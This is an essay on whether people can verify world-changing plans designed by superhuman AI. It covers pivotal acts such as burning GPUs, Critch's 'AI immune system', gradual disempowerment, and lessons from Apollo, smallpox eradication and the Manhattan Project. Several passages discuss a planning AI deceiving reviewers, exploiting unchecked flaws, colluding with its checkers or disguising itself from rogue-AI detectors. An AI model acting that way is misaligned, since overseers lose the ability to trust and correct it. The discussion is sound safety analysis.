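Later in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the council's puzzle. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. If it were true, there would be a fixed number *c* above zero such that every method of solving 3-SAT needs about 2^*cn* steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* proposals. With *c* = 0.1, for example, every ten extra proposals would at least double the work. Researchers had based many other results on the hypothesis. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the AI found an algorithm that beats any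 such limit once the puzzle is large enough, along with a Lean proof that it works.

The new algorithm does not make finding as easy as checking. Its running time is 2 raised to the power *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), give or take a constant factor in the exponent. The factor multiplying *n* shrinks toward zero as the puzzle grows, but extremely slowly. With natural logarithms and the constant left out, it is about 0.71 for a million proposals and about 0.36 when *n* is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

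How quickly people caught up matters most for Premise 1. Researchers had worked with the hypothesis for 27 years without finding the refutation. By Wednesday, October 28, in the same week that OpenAI announced it, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They had lacked the idea, but once they saw it they could follow it and even explain it better. This is a real example, unlike Alice's imaginary theorem-prover, of people checking something they had not been able to produce.

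People can also check a proof without really understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the proof, his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow had none. He only understood the result years later, after working out a different proof with a colleague. He also says he gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusts those who have read them. So Yudkowsky's standard of working everything out oneself is stricter than the one mathematicians hold each other to.

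### From theorems to plans

None of these proofs would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Critics who use them against Premise 1 have to argue that plans for acting in the world resemble theorems in the ways that make theorems easy to check, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

A theorem has a complete statement, and a checker needs nothing else to know what the proof has to establish. Even in mathematics, getting the statement right takes care. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks correct. It asserts that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In this case the mistake is harmless, since Lean would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean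 will accept a proof of it. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

Some statements are also long. Another example from Xena is an AI-written proof that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones. A plan to end the acute risk period would need a statement like "nobody builds a catastrophic AI, and nothing else terrible happens", and nobody knows how to define "terrible" even at that length. People could settle for something less, such as davidad's short list of features that would make survival very likely, or proofs about how one AI system behaves, but they would then have checked only what they had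 managed to write down.

Mathematicians can also fail as often as they like. The OpenAI model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, Fortnow notes, and its failures used little more than computing time. People can discard bad plans on paper just as freely. But they can't try again after the first full attempt to carry out a plan if failure would kill everyone. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and smaller failures beforehand. His optimism about checking therefore depends on being able to run informative trials safely.

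In the experimental sciences, running trials is now often the slow part. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on how people use AI models for scientific work. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent checking AI output. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) puts the share with a growing backlog at nearly half, and describes the problem as a gap between what scientists can design or predict and what they can validate.

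AI has made hypotheses easier to produce, so more of them are waiting to be tested in the same laboratories. The survey doesn't show that testing each one has become harder. A backlog means that people can't check everything soon, not that they can't check a given hypothesis. But a plan to end the acute risk period has a deadline, and one that takes ten years to test is no use if people have two years.

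Counting only the time it takes to have an idea can be misleading, as a case from microbiology shows. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to an AI system called Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts that the system returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's own first. Penadés could tell at once that it was right because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory without those results would still have had a lot of work to do to test the five plausible ideas. According to Google DeepMind, which built the system, the suggestion would still have saved the team years.

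The remaining difference between checking a proof and checking a plan is the risk of deception. Lean checks a proof's steps, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it, and a dishonest author gains nothing by being persuasive. Even so, the mathematician who writes Xena ran Anthropic's 13 million lines of code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. Compiling the code took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. These requirements are manageable for a proof, but a plan for the world depends on people who can be charmed, frightened or bribed, and no program can confirm that the planner has left out nothing important.

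Christiano suggests having AI systems search for flaws in each other's plans. This would help with deception, as long as the searchers are not colluding with the planner and people can confirm what they find. It works best on flaws that someone can demonstrate. Someone can easily demonstrate a software vulnerability by breaking in, but it would be much harder to show that a policy will cause a war in eight years.

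### Which plans the premise fits

Premise 1 is most convincing for plans like Yudkowsky's proposal for microscopic machines. The decisive step depends on science people don't have, they can't safely try it on a small scale first, and the AI that designed it may be hiding something. An engineer who couldn't have designed such a machine has little hope of verifying that it will destroy every GPU and then stop. The premise is also fairly convincing for plans that depend on predicting how millions of people will react to something new, because those reactions can't be tested in a laboratory.

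The claim that people could have carried out unaided any plan they can check is much less convincing if the AI supplies labor for a job people already understand, since they can divide the checking among themselves and test the parts. It also fails if the AI supplies an idea that people can confirm with a proof or with trials whose failure would do little harm. People could not have carried out these plans unaided, at least not in time, but they could check them without relying on the AI's assurances.

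Many real plans would mix the two kinds, and then whether people can check the plan depends on the part that is hardest to check. Wentworth has argued that if survival depends on a single property of an AI system and people can't check it, they gain little from having checked all the others. A plan might consist of 200 pages that any competent official could review and one chemical process that nobody understands. If the process could kill everyone, people who have reviewed only the 200 pages have not checked the plan. They could ask for a version without the process, and Premise 1 would then depend on whether that version was still strong enough to end the acute risk period.

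## Whether large effects need complex plans or a single decisive act

A plan that ends the acute risk period has to change what every AI developer on Earth can do. The size of a plan's effect is a poor guide to how complicated the plan is, so we can't infer from this large effect that the plan must be too complicated to check.

### What makes a plan hard to check

Four other properties might make a plan hard to check: how many steps it has, how new its mechanism is, how much its success depends on unknown facts, and how strongly people oppose it. A few everyday plans show that none of these has to increase with the size of the effect.

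| Plan | Effect | Steps | Novelty | Dependence on unknown facts | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a country's clocks forward an hour | Large | Few | Low | Low | Weak |
| Assemble a mechanical watch | Small | Many | Low | Low | None |
| Mend a cup with a new, well-tested glue | Small | Few | High | Low | None |
| Release rabbits on an island that has none | Large | Few | Low | High | None |
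| Beat a grandmaster at chess | Small | Many | Low | Low | Strong |

Changing a country's clocks affects millions of people, but one official could check most of the plan in an afternoon. Releasing rabbits on an island is a single step that is easy to understand, but the rabbits might die out in a month or eat all its vegetation.

A plan with many steps is slow to check, but it can still be checked. If each step takes an hour, 10,000 steps take five work-years, and reviewers can share the work. Overlooked flaws are a bigger worry than time. Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fatal flaw that its reviewer misses. The chance that at least one gets through is then 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A second reviewer who catches 99% of what the first one misses lowers that to about 1%, provided the steps don't affect one another.

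People may be unable to judge a new mechanism from its design alone, just as people in the Middle Ages could not have judged the design of an air conditioner. But this mainly prevents them from checking a plan when nobody can test the mechanism safely.

Unknown facts can make even a very short plan too hard to check. Researchers in automated planning study a precise version of this problem, called conformant planning. An ordinary plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, while a conformant plan is a fixed sequence that must reach the goal from every starting state that might be the real one, without any observations along the way. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts make about a million possible starting states, and the same few actions must work in all of them.

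*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) says that checking a conformant plan is hard even when its length is limited. Finding one is harder, and *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* cites a result by Turner that the general problem is in a class computer scientists believe is harder than NP, even for plans with a single action.

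These results are about the worst cases. Planners can turn some uncertain problems into ordinary planning problems, roughly when only a few unknown facts bear on any one goal or condition. People also have an easier task if they can stop and look. A driver who doesn't know how deep a river is can get out and measure it, but nobody can stop to check during a plan that has to happen everywhere at once.

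Unknown facts are more dangerous when an opponent can exploit them. Suppose one of a warehouse's 100 doors has a broken lock, and the owner doesn't know which. A passer-by who tries one door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, but a burglar who tries them all will succeed. A plan that works in 99% of cases may therefore be good enough when the only threat is bad luck, but worthless against a determined opponent. That opponent could be the AI that wrote the plan, which might have a good idea of what the reviewers had not checked.

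The size of the effect still matters, because it determines how sure people need to be. A small doubt about whether glue will hold a cup together matters little, but the same doubt about a plan is serious if the plan's failure could kill everyone.

### Burning all GPUs

By these standards, Yudkowsky's usual example is about as hard to check as a plan can be, even though it has few steps. People would approve a design, build the first machines and release them. The mechanism would be new, and the machines would have to travel the world through the open air, find every GPU, and leave people, bacteria and hospitals unharmed. Governments and companies that own GPUs would have good reason to resist, perhaps by arresting the developers or bombing their laboratory.

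Destroying the GPUs once wouldn't be enough either, because factories can make more. In Yudkowsky's fuller version, the machines also stop anyone from building new networks of GPUs. AI developers might then use other kinds of processor, or design a chip that the machines misclassify as harmless. The plan is therefore more like permanent policing than a single act, because it has to keep working as its opponents learn to evade it.

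In an online discussion of his debate with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky wrote that releasing such machines over the whole Earth is a bigger alignment problem than "the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see". He didn't name the easier act. If it also requires releasing machines into an open environment, burning GPUs is a fair stand-in for it. But if it could be done inside a laboratory, people might be able to test it, and the main reasons for thinking people can't check the GPU plan wouldn't apply.

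One proposal is to have an AI design a few complicated machines within a small volume of space, while thinking about nothing outside it. People could probably test those machines, but they would still have to predict what would happen when somebody used them to stop rivals.

Yudkowsky also treats opposition as a separate problem from alignment. In the same discussion, he wrote that even if developers could align the AI, somebody would have to carry out the act, and no government he could think of would understand why it was necessary. He called this a "sociological problem" that he didn't know how to solve, though it seemed to him much less impossible than alignment.

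### Christiano's case against a single act

Christiano thinks the search for a single act is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how risky unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy" that would otherwise let an unaligned AI grow at an explosive rate. Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as badly defended computers that a rogue AI might break into, or paid work that no other AI is doing. If aligned systems have already secured the computers and taken the work, the rogue AI has fewer ways to grow.

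Christiano also objects to the amount of power a pivotal act would take. A laboratory strong enough to restrict everybody's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would rightly see that as a threat to their survival. He argues that preferring a pivotal act to ordinary ways of influencing policy requires extreme confidence about how governments behave. He admits that an agreement to restrict computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is.

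If Christiano is right, people will judge many smaller proposals, such as a security update or an experiment on deceptive AI, much as they do now, and will never have to judge one enormous plan. He doubts that a surviving world would have a "plan" in Yudkowsky's sense.

Small improvements can add up. Take again an invented annual risk of 2%, which gives a 33% chance of catastrophe over 20 years. If ten measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, they cut the annual risk to about 0.2% and the 20-year risk to about 4%. But this calculation assumes that every measure reduces every kind of danger. If half of the original risk comes from a form of attack that none of the measures affects, the 20-year risk falls only to about 20%.

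Some researchers think such gaps are likely. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop a rogue one, because attack can be easier than defense and because people may not trust the good AIs enough. For instance, a government might refuse to let any AI guard its nuclear weapons, but a rogue AI would attack them without permission. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks the solution may have to be as extreme as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI.

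Making improvements one after another can also take too long. Thirty improvements that each took a month would take two and a half years, but in Yudkowsky's examples in *AGI Ruin*, there are often only six months before a rival destroys the world.

How much ordinary improvements can help depends on how suddenly dangerous AI arrives. Christiano expects AI systems to get better at research gradually. He argues that before any AI can design Yudkowsky's microscopic machines, earlier systems will have either greatly advanced human research or killed people in "more boring ways". Ordinary improvements would then begin well before the deadline, and many groups could work on them at once. But if the decisive abilities arrive in one jump, people may have only months to act before a rival makes the same jump.

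### Critch's pivotal processes

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course, but he doesn't want one actor to make it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he separates the outcome from the way people bring it about.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet far more secure and use a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the parts.

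Critch thinks a process would be safer than a single decisive act, partly because it can change the world piecemeal rather than all at once. (He also thinks that merely intending to act alone does harm.) A piecemeal process should also be easier to check, since one country could install a few emitters while the others watched.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example seems less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. Critch had already said the example needed much more detail and asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would work.

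Other commenters tried to supply some of that detail. One, who had worked on secure hardware, sketched a system in which a cluster of computers inspects internet traffic and sends encrypted alerts in a fixed format to an isolated supervisor. People would review each alert before anyone acted on it. Engineers know how to build and test most of these parts, but the commenter doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" meaningfully described anything a computer could look for.

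Another commenter thought that every kind of detector would have a serious weakness. An imprecise detector will either shut down every computer or miss the rogue AI, depending on how easily it raises the alarm. A precise detector that never changes has to recognize AI systems that nobody had seen when it was built. Engineers could update it, but then attackers could get in through the updates. So people could check most of the immune system but not the detector, because nobody knows what a rogue AI looks like from outside, and the AI would have every reason to disguise itself.

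Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected more generally that talk of processes might encourage plans like Rube Goldberg machines, which do something simple in an absurdly roundabout way. The extra steps, layers and actors would hide the part of the plan meant to achieve the result and make the plan's flaws harder to spot.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, answered that thinking in terms of acts keeps people from asking which small shifts could together move the world to a safer equilibrium. Bensinger guessed that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance it will be a pivotal process. Kulveit guessed that planned pivotal acts had about the same chance of being the solution.

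Bensinger is right that extra steps have a downside. But when several governments must each approve a plan, some flaws become easier to find, because each government has its own experts and its own reasons to look for them. Flaws in how the plan's parts work together are more likely to be missed, because none of those experts is responsible for checking that.

### Buying the outcome

*Why can’t we buy a pivotal event* asks whether a developer could use AI for the familiar task of making money. An AI weak enough to be safe might win $10 trillion on the stock markets before they shut down. The developer would use the money to get GPUs banned worldwide and enforce their destruction. The author expects that an intelligence service much smaller than the CIA could locate the hardware. If all this worked, it would be the kind of weak pivotal act that Yudkowsky says does not exist. People could also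 check much of the plan, since it would consist mainly of trades, laws and inspections.

But a weak AI may not be able to make that much money. Christiano's point about free energy applies to markets too, because once many traders use AI, they will already have taken most of the profits that a weak AI could find. An AI that could still win $10 trillion from them might well be strong enough to be dangerous.

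Spending the money would be harder still. Paying people to give up their GPUs would raise the price and encourage factories to make more, so the developer would need a ban. Only governments can impose one, and a government that considers GPUs vital to its security may refuse any offer. The last country to agree could demand almost anything, because the money spent on all the others would achieve little without its agreement. Rivals would also keep catching up while the developer negotiated.

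*AI Safety Endgame Stories* raises the concern that many promising accounts of how alignment work could help amount to "acquire power, then use it for good", and attributes this partly to a bias toward simple plans. People may be able to check how someone would acquire the power, but it is much harder to check what that person would then do with it.

### When sound steps add up badly

People might check every step of a plan and still not have checked the plan. Suppose that a country has emitters like Critch's and takes three precautions:

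- The security ministry sets the emitters to disable any data center where its software detects a rogue AI.
- The energy ministry has AI in one data center balance the power grid, with a second data center ready to take over.
- The communications ministry makes all data centers run the same security software, so that engineers can repair a flaw everywhere within a day.

Each precaution is sensible by itself. Suppose a false alarm disables any given data center on one day in a thousand. If the alarms are independent, both of the grid's data centers fail on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. But a mistake in the shared software can set off every alarm together. If all false alarms come from such mistakes, both centers fail about once every three years. The power then goes out, and the emitters have just disabled the computers that should restore it. The energy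 ministry had assumed that its two centers would fail independently, but because of the communications ministry's precaution, they no longer do.

Reviewers can find this failure only by looking at all three precautions together. A large team could examine the 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three in a 30-step plan, but the plan has more than a billion combinations of steps in total.

Reviewers can avoid much of that work if they know what must stay true of the whole system. Here, they could require that one of the grid's data centers always run different software and stay out of range of the emitters. An inspector could confirm that quickly without studying every combination. The country could also try the three precautions together in one region, where a blackout would do less damage.

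Other bad combinations might take years to show. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their civilization as AI improves step by step, even if no AI systems coordinate to seize power. Machines would replace people in work, decision-making and even companionship, and governments and companies would have less reason to serve people they no longer needed. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, would depend less on its citizens.

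*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. These decisions also become hard to reverse, because once AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up.

This is a problem for Christiano's alternative, because using aligned AI to fill every opening would also give AI much of the world's work. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the loss of control, and nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Christiano raises a related concern that people may not be able to recognize the consequences of some bad actions for many years, and that by then the world may be too complex for them to judge whether those consequences are good or bad.

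*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of these scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A plan that halted progress would make that assumption false, so the worry applies more to plans that spread AI through society than to plans that restrict it.

People would also be more likely to stop in time if they could measure how much control they still had. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of control may be too subtle to notice before people have given up their authority, but suggests that tracking these losses over time might reveal the trend before the worst effects occur. For instance, an army could record the share of its AI systems' decisions that an officer still had time to reverse, and stop adding AI when that share fell below an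 agreed level. Researchers have yet to work out what level would give enough warning.

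## Past world-changing projects and what their overseers understood

Historians know a good deal about what the people in charge understood in four world-changing projects that governments approved: Apollo, the eradication of smallpox, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Manhattan Project. No one person understood the whole plan in any of them. The people who gave approval usually understood the goal, the rough method and a few of the risks, and left the rest to specialists who each understood a part.

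A group that divides the work can check far more than any of its members could alone. But specialists can miss a problem that involves more than one of their subjects, as the three ministries did in the example of the emitters and the power grid. Each project therefore needed a way to check whether the parts worked together.

### Apollo

In April 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. NASA could answer quickly because it had considered a crewed landing as early as 1959 and begun concept studies in 1960, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. In January 1961, NASA's managers had also asked a committee to work out what a landing program would involve, how much it would cost and how long it would take, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*.

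Kennedy heard a much simpler version. GW Magazine reports that his advisers told him both countries would need to build a large new rocket and that the United States could win that competition. They also said leadership in space would bring prestige in the Cold War. Kennedy accepted this and put the goal to Congress on May 25. He set out the task in "a few short paragraphs", as American Spacecraft's *An Assessment of the Decision* puts it, and left NASA to work out the rest.

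The Apollo program cost more than $25 billion. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, and *James E. Webb and the Grand Strategy of the Moon Landing* reports that contractors employed 400,000 people at the peak. More than 250 subcontractors supplied millions of parts for the Saturn rockets alone, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. No president or single engineer could have checked all those parts.

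Kennedy couldn't easily judge even the largest technical choices. In 1962 NASA chose lunar orbit rendezvous, in which a small craft lands while the main ship waits in orbit around the Moon. According to NASA, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, opposed the choice, and Kennedy learned of the dispute while touring NASA's installations that September. NASA kept its plan and it worked, but Kennedy had no way to work out for himself beforehand which side was right.

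NASA's engineers checked that plan mainly by testing it in stages. They tested parts on the ground, flew rockets without crews, and then sent crews into orbit around the Earth and later the Moon before attempting a landing. Even so, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft. NASA also centralized authority over the program and emphasized systems engineering, the job of making all the parts work together. American Spacecraft's *A Meaning for Apollo* describes systems engineering as critical to the program's success. Two astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969, and the whole crew came home safely. Kennedy's goal was simple enough that anyone with a television could check that NASA had reached it.

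### Smallpox

The smallpox campaign had to work in dozens of countries at once, many of them poor and some at war. In 1966, when the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) set a goal of eradicating it within ten years. The government delegates who approved the program could easily understand the main idea. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection, health workers could recognize the disease by its rash, and it usually spread slowly, through close contact.

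Smallpox eradication was also cheap. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history, puts international spending from 1967 to 1979 at $98 million and estimates that the affected countries spent about $200 million more. WHO delegates had endorsed eradication unanimously in 1959 but approved the 1967 budget by a very narrow margin.

WHO had at most 150 professional staff on the program in any year, and they guided as many as 150,000 workers. They could not make any country take part. According to another chapter, *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, they worked from broad principles rather than a "comprehensive master plan". WHO called its handbook for field staff a draft because it expected field staff to find better methods.

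Part of the original plan to eradicate smallpox was wrong. Vaccination teams were supposed to reach at least 80% of the population, while other workers found the remaining cases and contained each outbreak. The 80% figure had no scientific basis. It was what WHO thought a well-run campaign could achieve, and it wasn't always enough. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes a 1969 survey in Central Java, which had 23 million people. More than 95% of them had been vaccinated, but the province still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the million or so people the vaccinators had missed.

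Researchers in what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh found that smallpox cases came in clusters and that the disease spread less easily than most people believed. D.A. Henderson, who led the WHO eradication program, recalled in Healio (2013) that William Foege and local staff in eastern Nigeria contained outbreaks rapidly with limited measures. Health workers who found a case quickly, isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby could stop an outbreak without vaccinating the whole country.

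WHO took years to persuade national officials, who were used to mass vaccination, to give priority to finding and containing outbreaks. Its headquarters recommended this from 1969, and in 1972 it proposed that they stop mass vaccination altogether. The official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, concedes that this proposal was "extreme and simplistic" but says it seemed necessary to change national strategies. By 1977 some WHO advisers in Somalia thought it heretical to conduct mass vaccination anywhere. The history concludes that mass vaccination alone eliminated smallpox, or would have, in South America and most of Africa, but not in the densely populated countries of Asia.

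Nobody fully understood the plan in 1967, including the people who wrote it. They made up for this by counting cases, so they could see where the plan was failing even if they didn't know why. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977. Since 1973, WHO had been sending independent commissions to countries where the disease had been endemic, at least two years after each country's last known case. WHO deliberately included some of the most skeptical scientists, and most countries let the commissions go anywhere and see any records they wanted. The commissions checked the result far more thoroughly than the delegates had checked the plan.

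### The Montreal Protocol

Governments negotiating the Montreal Protocol in 1987 had to act before scientists were sure how serious ozone depletion was. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DeSombre points out that when the talks began, negotiators were uncertain about both the harm and the cost of preventing it. Benedick (2005), the lead American negotiator, said in Senate testimony that the treaty accepted substantial short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers".

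The Montreal Protocol had no single budget or workforce, because thousands of companies had to change what they made or bought. Officials in the Reagan administration argued intensely about the American position throughout 1986 and 1987, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Reagan then became the first head of state to endorse the treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Few senators could have followed the atmospheric chemistry, but any of them could understand the main commitment, which was for countries to cut their production and consumption of five major chemicals to half of 1986 levels by 1999.

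Governments also had to weigh the claims of companies that knew more about CFCs than they did and had money at stake. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* recounts that in 1987 representatives of DuPont, a giant CFC producer, told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis. Of the four projects, this one came closest to making overseers judge the claims of a better-informed party that might want to mislead them. They managed it partly because scientists outside the industry could measure ozone themselves. But DuPont's advantage over those scientists was far smaller than the one a superintelligence would have over people.

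The negotiators designed the protocol so that it could be revised if they turned out to be wrong, and the Foreign Service Journal (2010) considers this flexibility perhaps its greatest strength. Governments set up expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics, and promised to reconsider the treaty's terms regularly in light of their findings. They then tightened the rules repeatedly. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that the treaty covered 96 chemicals by 2008, and the UN's environment program estimated that by 2006 the world had stopped using 96% of the substances the treaty regulated. A government that signed in 1987 didn't need to know whether a 50% cut would be enough, as long as it could ask for a deeper cut later.

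### The Manhattan Project and the burning atmosphere

The Manhattan Project had the least informed overseers of the four projects because it was secret. Its first aim was to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. It cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. President Franklin Roosevelt approved it on the advice of scientists, and Congress paid for it although very few members knew what it was. Harry Truman, who had to decide whether to use the bomb, received his first full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

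The scientists divided up the work too. According to *John Ward* (2020), J. Robert Oppenheimer was scientific director of the Los Alamos laboratory, Hans Bethe ran the theoretical division, and Enrico Fermi ran a division whose work included studying possible thermonuclear weapons. One group had to make an explosion squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) describes how the mathematician John von Neumann worked with Edward Teller, Stanislaw Ulam and George Kistiakowsky on models of the shaped charges. In July 1945, the scientists used the Trinity test to check that everything worked together.

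But one possible danger was too great to leave to a test. In 1942 Teller had suggested that a bomb might make the air burn. If nitrogen nuclei fused, they would release energy that heated more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Nautilus reports that Bethe didn't believe it and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later made a more careful analysis. They compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation, and wherever they were unsure of a number, they assumed the most dangerous value.

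The three physicists concluded that the losses would always exceed the gains. At the highest temperatures they considered, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but a bomb would have had to heat far more air than any then planned could. People were able to rule out one specific catastrophe without predicting everything the bomb would do. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes, though, that the physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They also called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

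Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who was then supervising his work, about the worry that a bomb could cause a global catastrophe. In an interview archived by Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton took it seriously enough to treat it as a main argument for setting up a separate laboratory. But according to Bethe, whom Horgan interviewed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Compton never saw the calculations that settled the matter. A magazine writer later reported that Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number.

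Even if the calculation had produced that number, it would have left out the chance that the calculation itself was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Suppose that the chance of disaster is *p* if a safety argument is sound and *q* if it is flawed, and that the chance of a flaw is *f*. The total chance of disaster is then

(1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*.

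Suppose *p* is Compton's three in a million, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster was 1%. (The last two figures are invented.) The total chance of disaster is then about 13 in a million, more than four times Compton's limit, and most of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

### Castle Bravo

In 1954, weapons scientists from Los Alamos seriously underestimated the power of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear test in the Marshall Islands. They expected it to release the energy of about 5 or 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. The explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and endangered ships outside the calculated danger zone, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. It caused the largest nuclear contamination accident in American history, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014).

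Writers have usually said that the designers overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, and so failed to realize how much it would add to the explosion. This was plausible because physicists knew very little about lithium-7 at the time. Between March and July 1954, their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fuel for fusion, rose more than sixfold.

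But Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the lithium-7 explanation is false. Modern computer simulations of the bomb at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the description of materials under extreme conditions, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

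For decades, specialists passed on a wrong explanation of the test, even in internal Los Alamos documents, although they had its full results, every reason to understand them and no one trying to deceive them. This is more worrying than the usual story, in which the designers overlooked one reaction, because designers can add a missed reaction to their list. The specialists could still improve their predictions by testing more bombs, but a plan that has to work on the first critical try can't be improved that way.

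The error was also larger than the narrowest margin in the analysis of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This doesn't mean the atmosphere was ever at risk, because the two numbers measure different things and the earlier analysis deliberately exaggerated the danger. But excellent physicists can get a calculation wrong by a factor of two or three, so a plan that nobody can test needs a much wider margin than that.

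### How far the comparison holds

Three of these projects reached their goals, and the Manhattan Project built its bomb (though after Germany had surrendered). But people remember successes better than failures. Health agencies also tried and failed to eradicate yellow fever, malaria and yaws (a skin and bone infection). The yellow fever campaign failed because the virus turned out to live in animals as well as people. Yaws returned because mild infections were hard to find and governments lost interest as cases fell.

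A plan can be easy to read and still depend on facts that nobody knows, as the malaria campaign did. Its planners set out detailed duties for staff at every level, so an overseer would have had more to read and check than in the smallpox plan. But they largely abandoned research and took ten years to recognize that they needed new tools and strategies.

The smallpox campaign could have failed too. Its official historians, several of whom had helped to run it, write that the gap between success and failure was narrow in a number of countries and that success often depended on lucky political developments. One success in four attempts is tolerable for disease campaigns, because health workers can try again, but not for plans that could kill everyone.

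The projects also faced much weaker opposition than a plan to stop AI developers would. The smallpox virus couldn't change its behavior in response to WHO's plans. Apollo's managers had to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, but they didn't have to keep the Soviet Union from getting there. DuPont could lobby against limits on CFCs, but it had to obey the law.

The Manhattan Project is the closest of the four to a pivotal act, since it gave one country a decisive new technology before anyone else had it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, so a large lead did not end the race by itself. The United States had not tried to prevent the Soviet bomb by force, so the case doesn't show whether force would have worked.

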